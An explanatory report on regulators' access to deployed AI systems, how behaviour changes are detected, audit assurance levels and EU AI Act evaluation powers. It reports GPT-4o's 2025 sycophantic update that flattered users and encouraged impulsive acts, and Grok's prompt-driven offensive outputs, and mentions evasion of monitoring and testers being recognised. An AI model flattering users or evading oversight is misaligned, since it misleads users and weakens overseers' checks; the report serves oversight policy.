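# Regulators' access to deployed AI systems and the detection of changes in their behaviour

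## What a deployed AI system is and how its behaviour changes

After a regulator examines an AI system, the provider may train the model further, rewrite the instructions that steer it or move it to other machines, and the system may then answer differently. Chatbots and coding assistants run on their providers' servers, so a change can reach every user without anyone installing anything. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), regulators usually carry out an initial compliance assessment and then assume that the provider keeps serving the same model. That assumption may hold for months at a time, but users have no practical way to check it, and neither does a regulator without special access.

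### The parts of a deployed system

At the centre sits a model. A language model is a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, the weights, its developer sets by training on text. It handles text in tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). Given the text so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

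$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The temperature, $T$, sets how random the draw is. When $T$ is near zero, the software almost always picks the token with the highest score, and when $T$ is 1, it uses the model's own probabilities unchanged.

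A deployed AI system is a model together with the instructions, software and tools around it, all of which affect what the user reads. Users reach the model through an endpoint, an address that receives their requests and returns the answers. Before each user's message, the provider adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions on matters such as tone and forbidden subjects. Filters, often separate programs, check the request or the answer and can block it. Routing software decides which server handles the request, and sometimes which model. Many systems can also call tools such as a web browser or a calculator.

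| Part | What can change | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training (fine-tuning) on new examples or on users' ratings | The developer; sometimes a customer with its own tuned copy |
| System prompt | One added, deleted or reworded instruction | Whoever runs the application, down to a single employee |
| Filters | Stricter or looser blocking | The developer or the application provider |
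| Compression | Storing the weights at lower numerical precision (quantization), or deleting some of them | The developer or the host |
| Hardware and serving software | New chips, drivers or compilers | The host |
| Routing | A lighter model at busy hours; a different pool of servers | The host |
| Tools | A new search tool, or an update to an old one | The application provider, the user or the tool's owner |

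Providers make most of these changes for ordinary reasons: to cut costs, speed up answers or close a loophole in the safeguards. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) points out that they often do so without notice. Outside monitoring has since detected changes at several commercial providers. An insider or an attacker could also tamper with a system.

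Responsibility can be unclear because several companies may stand between the model and the user. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, distinguishes hosts, which make models available from their servers, from application providers, which build products on top of them. Each has only part of the information about what is running and how people use it. A hospital's chatbot could change because the hospital's supplier edited a prompt, or because the supplier's cloud provider replaced a compiler.

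### What counts as a change in behaviour

Getting two different answers to the same question is weak evidence that an AI system has changed, because the software draws tokens at random. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the variation. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that even the underlying probabilities fluctuated around their averages. Other users' requests processed in the same batch can slightly alter the arithmetic, and successive requests may run on different chips.

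Behaviour therefore has to be defined in terms of probability distributions. Let $p_t(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the system at date $t$ gives output $y$ to input $x$. The system's behaviour over a stated set of inputs is the collection of these distributions, and it changes between two dates if the distribution differs for at least one input in the set. The choice of inputs matters a great deal, because a tester who fixes a thousand questions learns only about behaviour on those questions and on any other inputs where behaviour happens to change with them.

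In practice testers usually compress the outputs into a score $s(x,y)$, for instance 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. The average score in real use is then

$$R_t=\sum_x q_t(x)\sum_y p_t(y\mid x)\,s_t(x,y)$$

where $q_t(x)$ is the share of requests that consist of input $x$. People in the field say that a system has "drifted" when $R_t$ moves, and the formula shows why the word causes confusion: four quite different events can move it.

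- **The system changes.** Somebody alters one of the parts in the table, and $p_t$ moves.
- **The users' inputs change.** OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, remarked in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. An unchanged system can do more harm if more of its requests come from an area where it performs badly. Here $q_t$ moves.
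- **The world changes.** After an election, yesterday's correct answer about who governs a country is wrong, although the output is the same word for word. The scoring of that output, $s_t$, has to follow the facts.
- **The measuring instrument changes.** The tester swaps the questions, rewrites the grading rule or updates the software that does the grading. The reported number moves and nothing else has.

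Only the first of these four events is a behavioural change as defined above. A regulator can rule out changes in the users and the test by keeping the same questions and the same grading, but facts that go out of date need separate care. The other three still matter for public safety, but a provider could reasonably object to a finding that the system changed when only its users or the test had changed.

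### The ChatGPT comparison of 2023

The results of the best-known early attempt to measure such a change depended heavily on the choice of questions. In the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had become worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and to the matching versions of the older GPT-3.5. They left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1. The study is a fairly clean test of whether two versions of the same service behave alike. It is not evidence that OpenAI secretly replaced a model behind a fixed name, because OpenAI offered both versions openly under their dates.

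In the first version of one study, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that every number in the test was prime, so they tried 500 composite numbers. The March version called nearly everything prime, and the June version called nearly everything composite. They interpreted this to mean that no version was testing for divisors, that all were about equally bad at the task, and that the default answer had switched from prime to composite.

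Narayanan and Kapoor's broader objection depends on the difference between capability, what a model can do if someone finds the right prompt, and behaviour, what it does in response to a given prompt. Models get their capabilities mostly from the long and expensive first stage of training, which a developer doesn't repeat for a given model. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it can bring out capabilities or suppress them. They therefore accepted that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but denied that the study showed any loss of capability.

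The current edition of the study uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy on this balanced set falls from 84.0% in March to 51.1%. The March figure is hard to reconcile with "equally bad", since a system that called every number prime would score 50%. The choice of composites probably explains the discrepancy. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where roughly four composites in five are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30. The March version could apparently recognise composites with small factors but not those without them.

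Much of the March advantage also came from written-out reasoning. The prompt asked for step-by-step thinking, but the average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June, little more than a yes or no. Without that request, accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the disappearance of the reasoning. Both teams' evidence shows a large change in behaviour, but only weakly supports the claim that the model lost an ability. The distinction matters to regulators because a change in behaviour affects users even if no ability is lost, and a dangerous capability that fine-tuning has only suppressed might come back with a different prompt.

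Scores on the other tasks can mislead in similar ways. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70% between the same two versions, so whether the newer version looked worse or better depended on the grading rule. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of the individual answers changed because the June version corrected some old errors and made new ones.

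The study also shows how to separate change from chance. GPT-3.5 gave a different answer to 27% of opinion-survey questions in June than in March. Running the March version twice produced 2.8% disagreement, and running the June version twice produced 7.0%, so chance can't explain most of the difference between the two versions.

### Documented cases from 2025 and 2026

Chen and colleagues could compare dated versions. The more worrying cases happened in live products, where the old version was no longer available or users didn't know there was a new one.

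OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The company traced the fault to training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards answers that earn high ratings from a mix of signals, and OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to those signals for this update. OpenAI believes this and other changes, which each looked useful alone, together weakened the signal that had held sycophancy in check. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see the problem. It patched the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

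OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update before launch had looked good, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It didn't announce the release because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI gives no figure for the share of users affected, but ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), and the update went to the default model, so it presumably reached very many people. VentureBeat (2025) attributes the withdrawal to widespread user reports, while OpenAI cites both those reports and its internal monitoring.

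A developer can change an AI system's behaviour by editing its system prompt, without any training. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X, and it went wrong there three times in 2025. In February, an employee added an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that the employee did this without asking anyone for confirmation, and that xAI removed the instruction after X users spotted it in the prompt, which the company had left open to inspection. Users rarely find the cause of a change in behaviour as well as the symptom.

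At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone at xAI bypassed the company's review process and changed Grok's prompt again, according to a company statement quoted by Neowin (2025). For several hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, video games and other subjects. The change was obvious to users, and the computer scientist Jen Golbeck tested the bot herself, according to The Star's *Why was Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with South Africa's racial politics?* (2025). xAI explained the incident the next day. It promised to publish its system prompts and, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, to set up a 24-hour team to watch for bad answers that its automated systems miss.

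Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had changed the published prompt over the July 4 weekend to encourage "politically incorrect" claims. xAI instead blamed a software update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 that brought discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours. In a post quoted by Maginative (2025), Musk complained of "garbage" in the underlying model. These explanations may all be partly right, but an outsider who saw only Grok's answers couldn't have chosen between them. If xAI's explanation is correct, reading the published prompt would not have been enough to identify the cause either.

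Turkish authorities acted on the July episode after the public had already seen the posts. An Ankara prosecutor asked for restrictions after Grok insulted President Erdoğan, and a court approved a ban early on July 9, according to a press report carried in Value the Markets' *Musk's AI company scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025 were much harder to detect, because most requests went through normally. The company makes the Claude models and serves them on three families of chips, both directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. On August 5, its routing software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming version with a longer memory for text. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine adjustment on August 29 greatly increased the share,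 which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Once this had happened to a user, their later requests were likely to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed none.

Two more faults began on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other, a compiler bug, sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token, depending on unrelated factors such as which operations had run just before.

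Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints looked like the usual ones. Anthropic began investigating only in late August, about three weeks after the first fault. It gave its first public notice on September 9 (Willison, 2025) and published a full account, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025), on September 17. The postmortem acknowledges that the company's own tests missed the problem because they were noisy, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and because privacy rules limited what engineers could see of real conversations. The company also denied ever lowering quality to save capacity, a suspicion the episode had revived. It has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users.

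At the worst hour, the routing fault affected one in six requests on Anthropic's own service. On Amazon's platform it peaked at 0.18% of requests, and on Google's it affected fewer than four in a million. A tester monitoring the system by sending queries through either Amazon's or Google's platform would have had little chance of finding the fault.

On April 23, 2026, after about a month of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic published another postmortem and blamed three separate changes. The blog post *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (ice-ice-bear, 2026) summarises them as an altered default setting, a caching bug and a line in the system prompt. The caching bug made the assistant repeat and contradict itself, and Anthropic fixed it on April 10, according to Gaugr's blog. The system prompt line, added on April 16, told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer. Weeks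 of internal testing had shown no harm, but broader tests during the investigation found a 3% drop in quality, InfoQ (2026) reports, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. None of the three changes affected the interface through which outside developers query the models directly, so a regulator testing there would not have detected the decline that users of the product were experiencing.

Users, sometimes together with the provider's own staff, were the first to notice the faults in these episodes, and neither the companies' statements nor these press reports credit a regulator with discovering any of them. The more obvious the fault, the sooner people noticed it. Grok's outbursts took hours to attract notice and GPT-4o's flattery took a weekend, whereas the intermittent faults in Claude went on for weeks before anyone could identify them. These cases are also a biased sample, because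 a change that nobody notices produces no complaints and no postmortem, so they cannot show how many changes have gone unnoticed.

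## Kinds of access, from single tests to live monitoring

A regulator's chance of catching the next fault before users do depends on what its access lets it examine and when. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. A regulator with a full copy of a model and one week to study it can examine it in depth but learns nothing about the following month. Questioning a chatbot every hour for years reveals much less about its internal workings but much more about how its behaviour changes over time.

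### What a regulator can look at

Auditors describe levels of access in terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, a tester can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens). With white-box access, the tester can inspect the weights and internal computations. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add "outside-the-box" access, which means access to code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the company's own test results.

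Authors draw the boundaries differently. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning under white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues mostly list it under grey-box. For questions about change, it also helps to separate documents from the hosting infrastructure (servers, routing rules and serving software) and the logs of real use, both of which the outside-the-box category can also include.

| Object | What a regulator could conclude about change | What it could not |
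|---|---|---|
| Endpoint, black-box | Whether answers to its own questions differ from stored ones | Which part changed; what users ask; whether users' requests take the same route |
| Endpoint with log probabilities, grey-box | The same, with less random noise | The same |
| Weights, white-box | Whether two copies are identical; how the model behaves under any prompt the regulator tries | Whether the endpoint runs that copy, and with what prompt, filters and tools |
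| Documents | What the provider decided to change, when and why | Unrecorded changes, and faults that nobody intended |
| Hosting infrastructure | Which weights, software and routing rules were in place on a given date | What a change did to the answers |
| Logs of real use | What users asked and what they received | Anything the provider didn't log; answers to questions nobody asked |

The model served from an endpoint sometimes differs from the published weights. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and many companies serve those models from their own endpoints. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Gao and colleagues audited such endpoints and found that a third deviated from the reference weights. This doesn't prove fraud, since compression could also explain a deviation. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that an auditor with its own copy of the reference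 model can use log probabilities to detect even compression, but no software method works reliably against a provider determined to hide a substitution. Hardware that cryptographically signs a record of what it is running gives a stronger guarantee.

Outside auditors with endpoint access to a commercial service typically get a fixed, user-facing interface and have no control over prompts, sampling or the provider's logging, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026). They may also be testing the wrong endpoint. For example, the changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026 did not affect the interface for outside developers, so tests of that interface would have missed them.

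Logs are the most direct evidence of what users experienced, but a rise in harmful answers may reflect a change in users' requests rather than in the system. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes monitoring as relatively easy once a metric is chosen. Choosing the metric is difficult because every method of detecting anomalies needs a definition of an anomaly, and adding metrics produces more false alarms. A team that watches 100 measures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, would average one false alarm a day.

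Shen and colleagues also leave open which data a provider should keep. In their hypothetical example, a group that nobody had thought to monitor, such as people with a particular combination of legally protected characteristics, later complains of unfair treatment. If the logs lack the relevant details, nobody can check the complaint.

Where logs exist, a regulator can use them to examine a system's past behaviour. Querying an endpoint shows only current behaviour, so a regulator that stored no outputs in March can't use queries in June to find out how the system behaved then, unless the provider has kept the March version running.

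### How often it can look

A regulator can have any of these kinds of access once, at fixed intervals, on a standing basis (repeatedly, without a new request each time) or live. Live access means seeing what the system does for real users as it happens, through logs, samples of traffic or alerts. Sending the system a question every minute is not live access, because the questions come from the tester rather than from real users.

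The interval between tests matters a lot for short faults. Suppose that a fault lasts $d$ days and a regulator tests every $D$ days, on dates unrelated to the fault. If $d<D$, then

$$P(\text{some test falls within the fault})=\frac{d}{D}$$

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in service for roughly five days, so a monthly test would have had about one chance in six of coinciding with it. For Grok's July episode, which lasted 16 hours, the chance would have been about one in 45. A regulator running daily tests would certainly have tested the first and had two chances in three of testing the second, though it would still have needed to ask the right questions. Standing access also lets a regulator test on the day a complaint arrives.

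In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed outside assessments of AI systems as of December 2025 and found that most were one-off tests, mostly by evaluators with the same access as the public. They also list practical obstacles: very low query limits, updates during an evaluation that invalidated earlier results, and providers that switched to weaker or compressed models under heavy load without notice.

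The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week. More time allows better tests, but the model may change so much during those 20 days that the version evaluators test is too different from the one the company releases. Testing before release also can't detect changes made afterwards.

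Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, from black-box queries with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information, and suggest that the lowest level might suit a minor update to an existing model. This works only if someone knows in advance that the update is minor. Developers can misjudge this, as OpenAI did when it expected the effects of its April 2025 update to be subtle.

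### Why queries alone may not be enough

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside audits of the leading systems had, to public knowledge, relied on black-box access, sometimes with summary documents. They argued that this was insufficient for a rigorous audit, for these reasons:

1. An AI system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists but can't, without further assumptions, prove that none does.
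2. An auditor who sees only final answers can't study the parts separately, for instance the model without its filters.
3. The results depend on the auditor's choice of questions, and a developer who knows the questions may correct those answers and leave the underlying flaw.
4. Explanations drawn from outputs are unreliable. When a language model gives reasons for an answer, they often don't match the computation that produced it.
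5. Queries reveal little about the cause of a failure, which makes it harder to repair.

Deeper access helps with each of these. With white-box access, auditors can compute which changes to an input would make the model more likely to fail, whereas a black-box tester has to search by trial and error. They can also fine-tune the model to see whether dangerous abilities come back. Training data and internal test results help them trace a problem to its source.

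Sycophancy is one of Casper and colleagues' examples. A black-box auditor could tell a model that the user is conservative or liberal and compare the answers, but matching answers would be evidence only about the questions asked. A white-box auditor could train a classifier on the model's internal activity. If the classifier can't predict the user's politics, the model probably has no basis for flattering the user's political views. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

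The argument is convincing about how to find a model's worst failures. Detecting change is a different and in some ways easier task, since Chen and colleagues found large changes in GPT-4 using only queries. The first two premises still apply to it. In particular, a regulator may not be able to tell a stricter filter from a retrained model, and white-box access to a stored copy doesn't solve this if the servers are running something else.

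Companies object mainly on security grounds, because a leak could give away trade secrets and, if the weights got out, put a dangerous model in the wrong hands. In 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways, such as testing inputs and outputs, to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated, but the worry about leaks has some basis. Charnock and colleagues note that even log probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another.

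Casper and colleagues reply that other industries already manage such risks. An interface can run the auditor's analysis on the company's servers, so the weights never leave them. Auditors can work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities, and contracts can penalise leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Employees may even be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers.

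The interface is the least developed of these answers. Some intermediate results would allow an outsider to reconstruct the weights, so somebody has to decide which requests are safe. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tested a protected environment for evaluations, but Brundage and colleagues report that this had covered only small systems outside production. Some of the safeguards also suit temporary access better than standing access, such as the sensible security measure, mentioned by Charnock and colleagues, of using temporary accounts that are disabled automatically.

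### Matching audits to the pace of change

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed attempt to design audits that account for the passage of time. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to conduct them under public oversight, because they doubt that governments can keep enough technical staff and don't want to concentrate power over AI in one institution. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and might gain from a market for private audits. Under this scheme, a regulator would mostly supervise auditors and, in some cases, read their unredacted reports.

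The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Duration | Access to the system | Checks for change | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with token scores and with filters on or off | None required | Intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
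| 2: moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs | Some monitoring; a check that the audited model is the deployed one | Problems in systems they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; detailed logs | Automated detection of drift and undisclosed training | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
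| 4: very high | Continuous | Weights, training data and deployment settings; tamper-evident logs | Signed hardware records; unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered only the first level achievable immediately and thought the top two would not be achievable before 2027.

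Brundage and colleagues use "configuration drift" to mean that changes around an unchanged model have made an audit out of date. They propose checking each element about as often as it changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and serious incidents would each trigger a review. Automated systems would continuously monitor the answers at the endpoint, the configuration and patterns of use, and send alerts.

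Auditors would also list in each certificate the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users reach the system, along with the kinds of change that require a new evaluation. If one of those changes occurred, the certificate would lose its status automatically or carry a warning until someone had reviewed it. Similarly, an aviation organisation must seek an amendment to its approval when a change means that it no longer meets the requirements.

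This is a clear improvement on a certificate with no stated limits, but it works only if somebody notices the change. Companies are supposed to tell their auditors about changes in advance, but Anthropic couldn't have announced the routing and compiler faults of 2025 because it didn't know about them. Monitoring would have to catch such faults, yet the recommended minimum level requires none. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new certification.

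### Approved weights and a daily system prompt

Consider a regulator that has approved a model and holds an exact copy of its weights, while the provider rewrites the system prompt every morning. Leave filters and tools aside, and suppose that the provider really does serve the approved weights, $w$. Then the behaviour that users meet on day $t$ is

$$p_t(y\mid x)=f_w(y\mid s_t,x)$$

where $s_t$ is that day's system prompt, $x$ is the user's message and $f_w$ is the fixed function that the weights define. The regulator has $f_w$. It can run the model with any prompt it likes and learn a good deal about what the model can be made to do, but without $s_t$ it doesn't know which of these behaviours users are getting. The approval of the weights is still accurate, and it would have been just as accurate on the morning when Grok began to talk about South Africa.

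Access to the endpoint is of limited help. The regulator can compare the endpoint's answers with those of its own copy under the original prompt, but they may differ every day for an innocent reason, such as a change to the provider's prompt. *CertClaim* (2026) identifies this weakness in existing methods of checking which model a service runs. These methods compare the service with the claimed model in one reference configuration, so an honest provider's change of deployment looks like a substitution. The regulator would then have to ignore the differences or wrongly accuse the provider of replacing the approved model.

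If the provider instead files each new prompt with the regulator, the regulator can run its copy with the current prompt, repeat its tests within hours and compare the results with the endpoint's answers. If they match, the regulator has fairly good evidence of how the deployed system behaves on its test questions. If they don't, something other than the filed prompt has probably changed, though the regulator can't yet tell what. It would still need logs to learn what users are asking.

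The regulator also has to decide what its approval covers. Edits to the prompt can't breach an approval that covers only the weights, but an approval of the whole deployed system lapses at the first edit, which could come within a day. A certificate like the one Brundage and colleagues propose could instead allow any edit that passes a fixed set of tests. However, fixed tests can miss a harmful edit, as Anthropic's did with Claude Code's 100-word limit.

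## What access European Union law gives regulators

The European Union's AI Act regulates models and the systems built on them under different articles, which makes it awkward to apply to a provider that rewrites its system prompt every morning. The European Commission, the Union's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate and fine the companies that make these models. In an investigation, it can demand access to the model, including the weights and the servers. It is much less clear how long that access may last and whether it extends to the system that users talk to.

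### From information requests to fines

A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. The most advanced count as models "with systemic risk", and their providers must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of human control.

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, Article 91 lets it require a provider to supply documents and any other information needed to show that the provider complies with the Act. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. A regulator could use these requests to obtain a list of recent updates or the results of internal tests, and could ask again once the answers were out of date. However, a provider can only report what it knows. In mid-August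 2025, Anthropic could have answered every question honestly without mentioning its routing fault, because it had not yet discovered the fault.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text as it stood on July 27, 2026, gives two grounds for an evaluation:

1. The AI Office wants to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, and the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
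2. It wants to investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts.

On either ground, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, though the wording does not require the Board's consent. The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a period for providing access, and mention the fines for refusal. The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" about the company's own tests and safeguards. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

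These steps protect providers from arbitrary demands, but they take time. OpenAI would almost certainly have withdrawn the sycophantic GPT-4o before the AI Office had consulted the Board and obtained access.

If the Commission finds a problem, it can require corrective measures under Article 93 and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Under Article 101 it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Mondaq's summary, it can also fine a provider for ignoring an information request, answering it misleadingly or obstructing an evaluation.

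The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, sets out the enforcement procedure. A provider has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission fines it. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and apparent evidence of an infringement, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can also reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly. It generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, so evidence of how a model behaved on a particular day can matter long after the provider has replaced that model.

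### What the Commission can demand in an evaluation

Article 92 mentions source code and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends requests to another, and leaves the rest to "further appropriate technical means". Article 2 of the Implementing Regulation is far more specific. The Commission's decision must specify the tools, components and conditions of access, along with the time limit for providing it. The access has to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, and it may include:

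- **APIs.** These give the Commission black-box access, or grey-box access if the answers come with log probabilities.
- **Internal access.** The regulation doesn't define this, but it presumably covers company tools and model versions that the public can't use.
- **Source code and weights.** With the weights, the Commission has white-box access.
- **Hosting infrastructure.** This is the kind of access that might have exposed Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025.
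- **The system's state during an interaction.** The Commission may inspect and modify this state. The regulation gives no examples, but the text supplied to the model, including any system prompt, would be a natural candidate.

The access may extend to every level that the provider gives its own employees, and the list is not exhaustive. A company would therefore find it hard to argue that a tool its engineers use every day is too sensitive for the Commission, although it could still argue that the evaluation doesn't need it. Outside auditors typically get much less access, through the user-facing interface alone. But employees' access also has limits. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic's privacy rules restricted what its engineers could see of real conversations, and an evaluator with the same permissions would have had the same difficulty.

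The Commission can also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before an answer) and throughput (the number of requests handled in a given time). Such requirements can address a problem found by Brundage and colleagues, that query limits often hampered outside evaluators. An evaluation that needs a million queries would take more than two and a half years at 1,000 queries a day, but less than six days at two a second. Providers must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation.

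Finally, the Commission may require a provider to switch off any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the provider might learn the test questions, or recognise the tester and treat its queries differently from those of ordinary users. The provision does not cover logs of ordinary users' queries.

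A provider may be unable to check afterwards what an evaluator did with its model, which is a reasonable security concern. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring appointed experts to keep information confidential and maintain security protocols. The Commission must also consider any contracts between an expert and the provider, or another provider, over at least the previous 12 months. These safeguards reduce the chance of a leak, but if a leak occurs, they don't show what the evaluator did with the model, as an access log would.

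### Whether the access can be standing or live

Neither Article 92 nor the Implementing Regulation mentions standing access, so the following account of whether the Commission can have it is an interpretation of the two texts, not settled law.

The regulation's text supports repeated access within a single evaluation fairly well. It sets no maximum duration or number of queries. Its "time limit" appears to be the deadline for the provider to open access, not the date on which access ends. The access must also suit the objectives of the evaluation, and some objectives can't be met in one session. If the Commission wanted to know whether a safeguard against cyberattacks survived a provider's monthly updates, it would have to test the safeguard after several of them. One decision could reasonably provide for all those tests.

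Under Article 92, the Commission's request for access must set "the period within which the access is to be provided", which could mean either a deadline for providing access or a window during which access lasts. If it means a window, the Commission needs a new request to continue after the period expires.

The case for open-ended access is much weaker. The Commission has to state its purpose and reasons and rely on one of the two grounds. It must also specify the means and conditions of access, and the regulation's preamble cites proportionality as a reason for this requirement. A permanent connection kept in case something changes would have no specific objective against which to judge whether the access was appropriate.

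The Commission might try to get around this by defining the purpose broadly, for instance as investigating how a model's systemic risks develop over the next year. The second ground doesn't strictly depend on an alert from the experts, since the words "in particular" allow other reasons. A provider would probably reply that such an investigation was permanent supervision under the name of an evaluation. The dispute would be about whether the mere possibility of a future change is a systemic risk that the Commission may investigate now. Repeated tests with a stated question and an end date look defensible, but indefinite access without a specific concern probably doesn't.

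Article 14 of the regulation provides for "real or near real-time information" sent through APIs or equivalent means. The Commission must define the methods and duration of this sharing, and may first invite the provider to propose other methods. The drafters evidently expected some information to arrive as a continuous feed.

But this provision sits among rules on electronic signatures and acknowledgements of receipt. It is more naturally read as governing how information is sent once another article entitles the Commission to receive it, not as creating a separate right to a feed. It also doesn't specify what a feed would contain. A feed could include alerts, server settings or samples of users' conversations, which have very different consequences for privacy. Article 2 doesn't mention logs of real use, although employee-level access could include them. Even if the provision does allow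 a live feed, the Commission has to set a duration, so the feed would not be permanent by default.

The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on November 27, 2026, announces an online AI Office workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The illustrative questions for experts include whether this access should be continuous, fixed-term or periodic, and whether it should cover internal deployment logs, monitoring systems and incident records. The workshop concerns good evaluation practice and won't settle what Article 92 permits, but its results could influence what the Commission asks for.

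### The gap between the model and the system

An evaluation under Article 92 concerns a general-purpose model, which the Act describes as one that "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications" (definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*). In the Act's terms, therefore, editing the system prompt changes the product built on the model but not the model itself.

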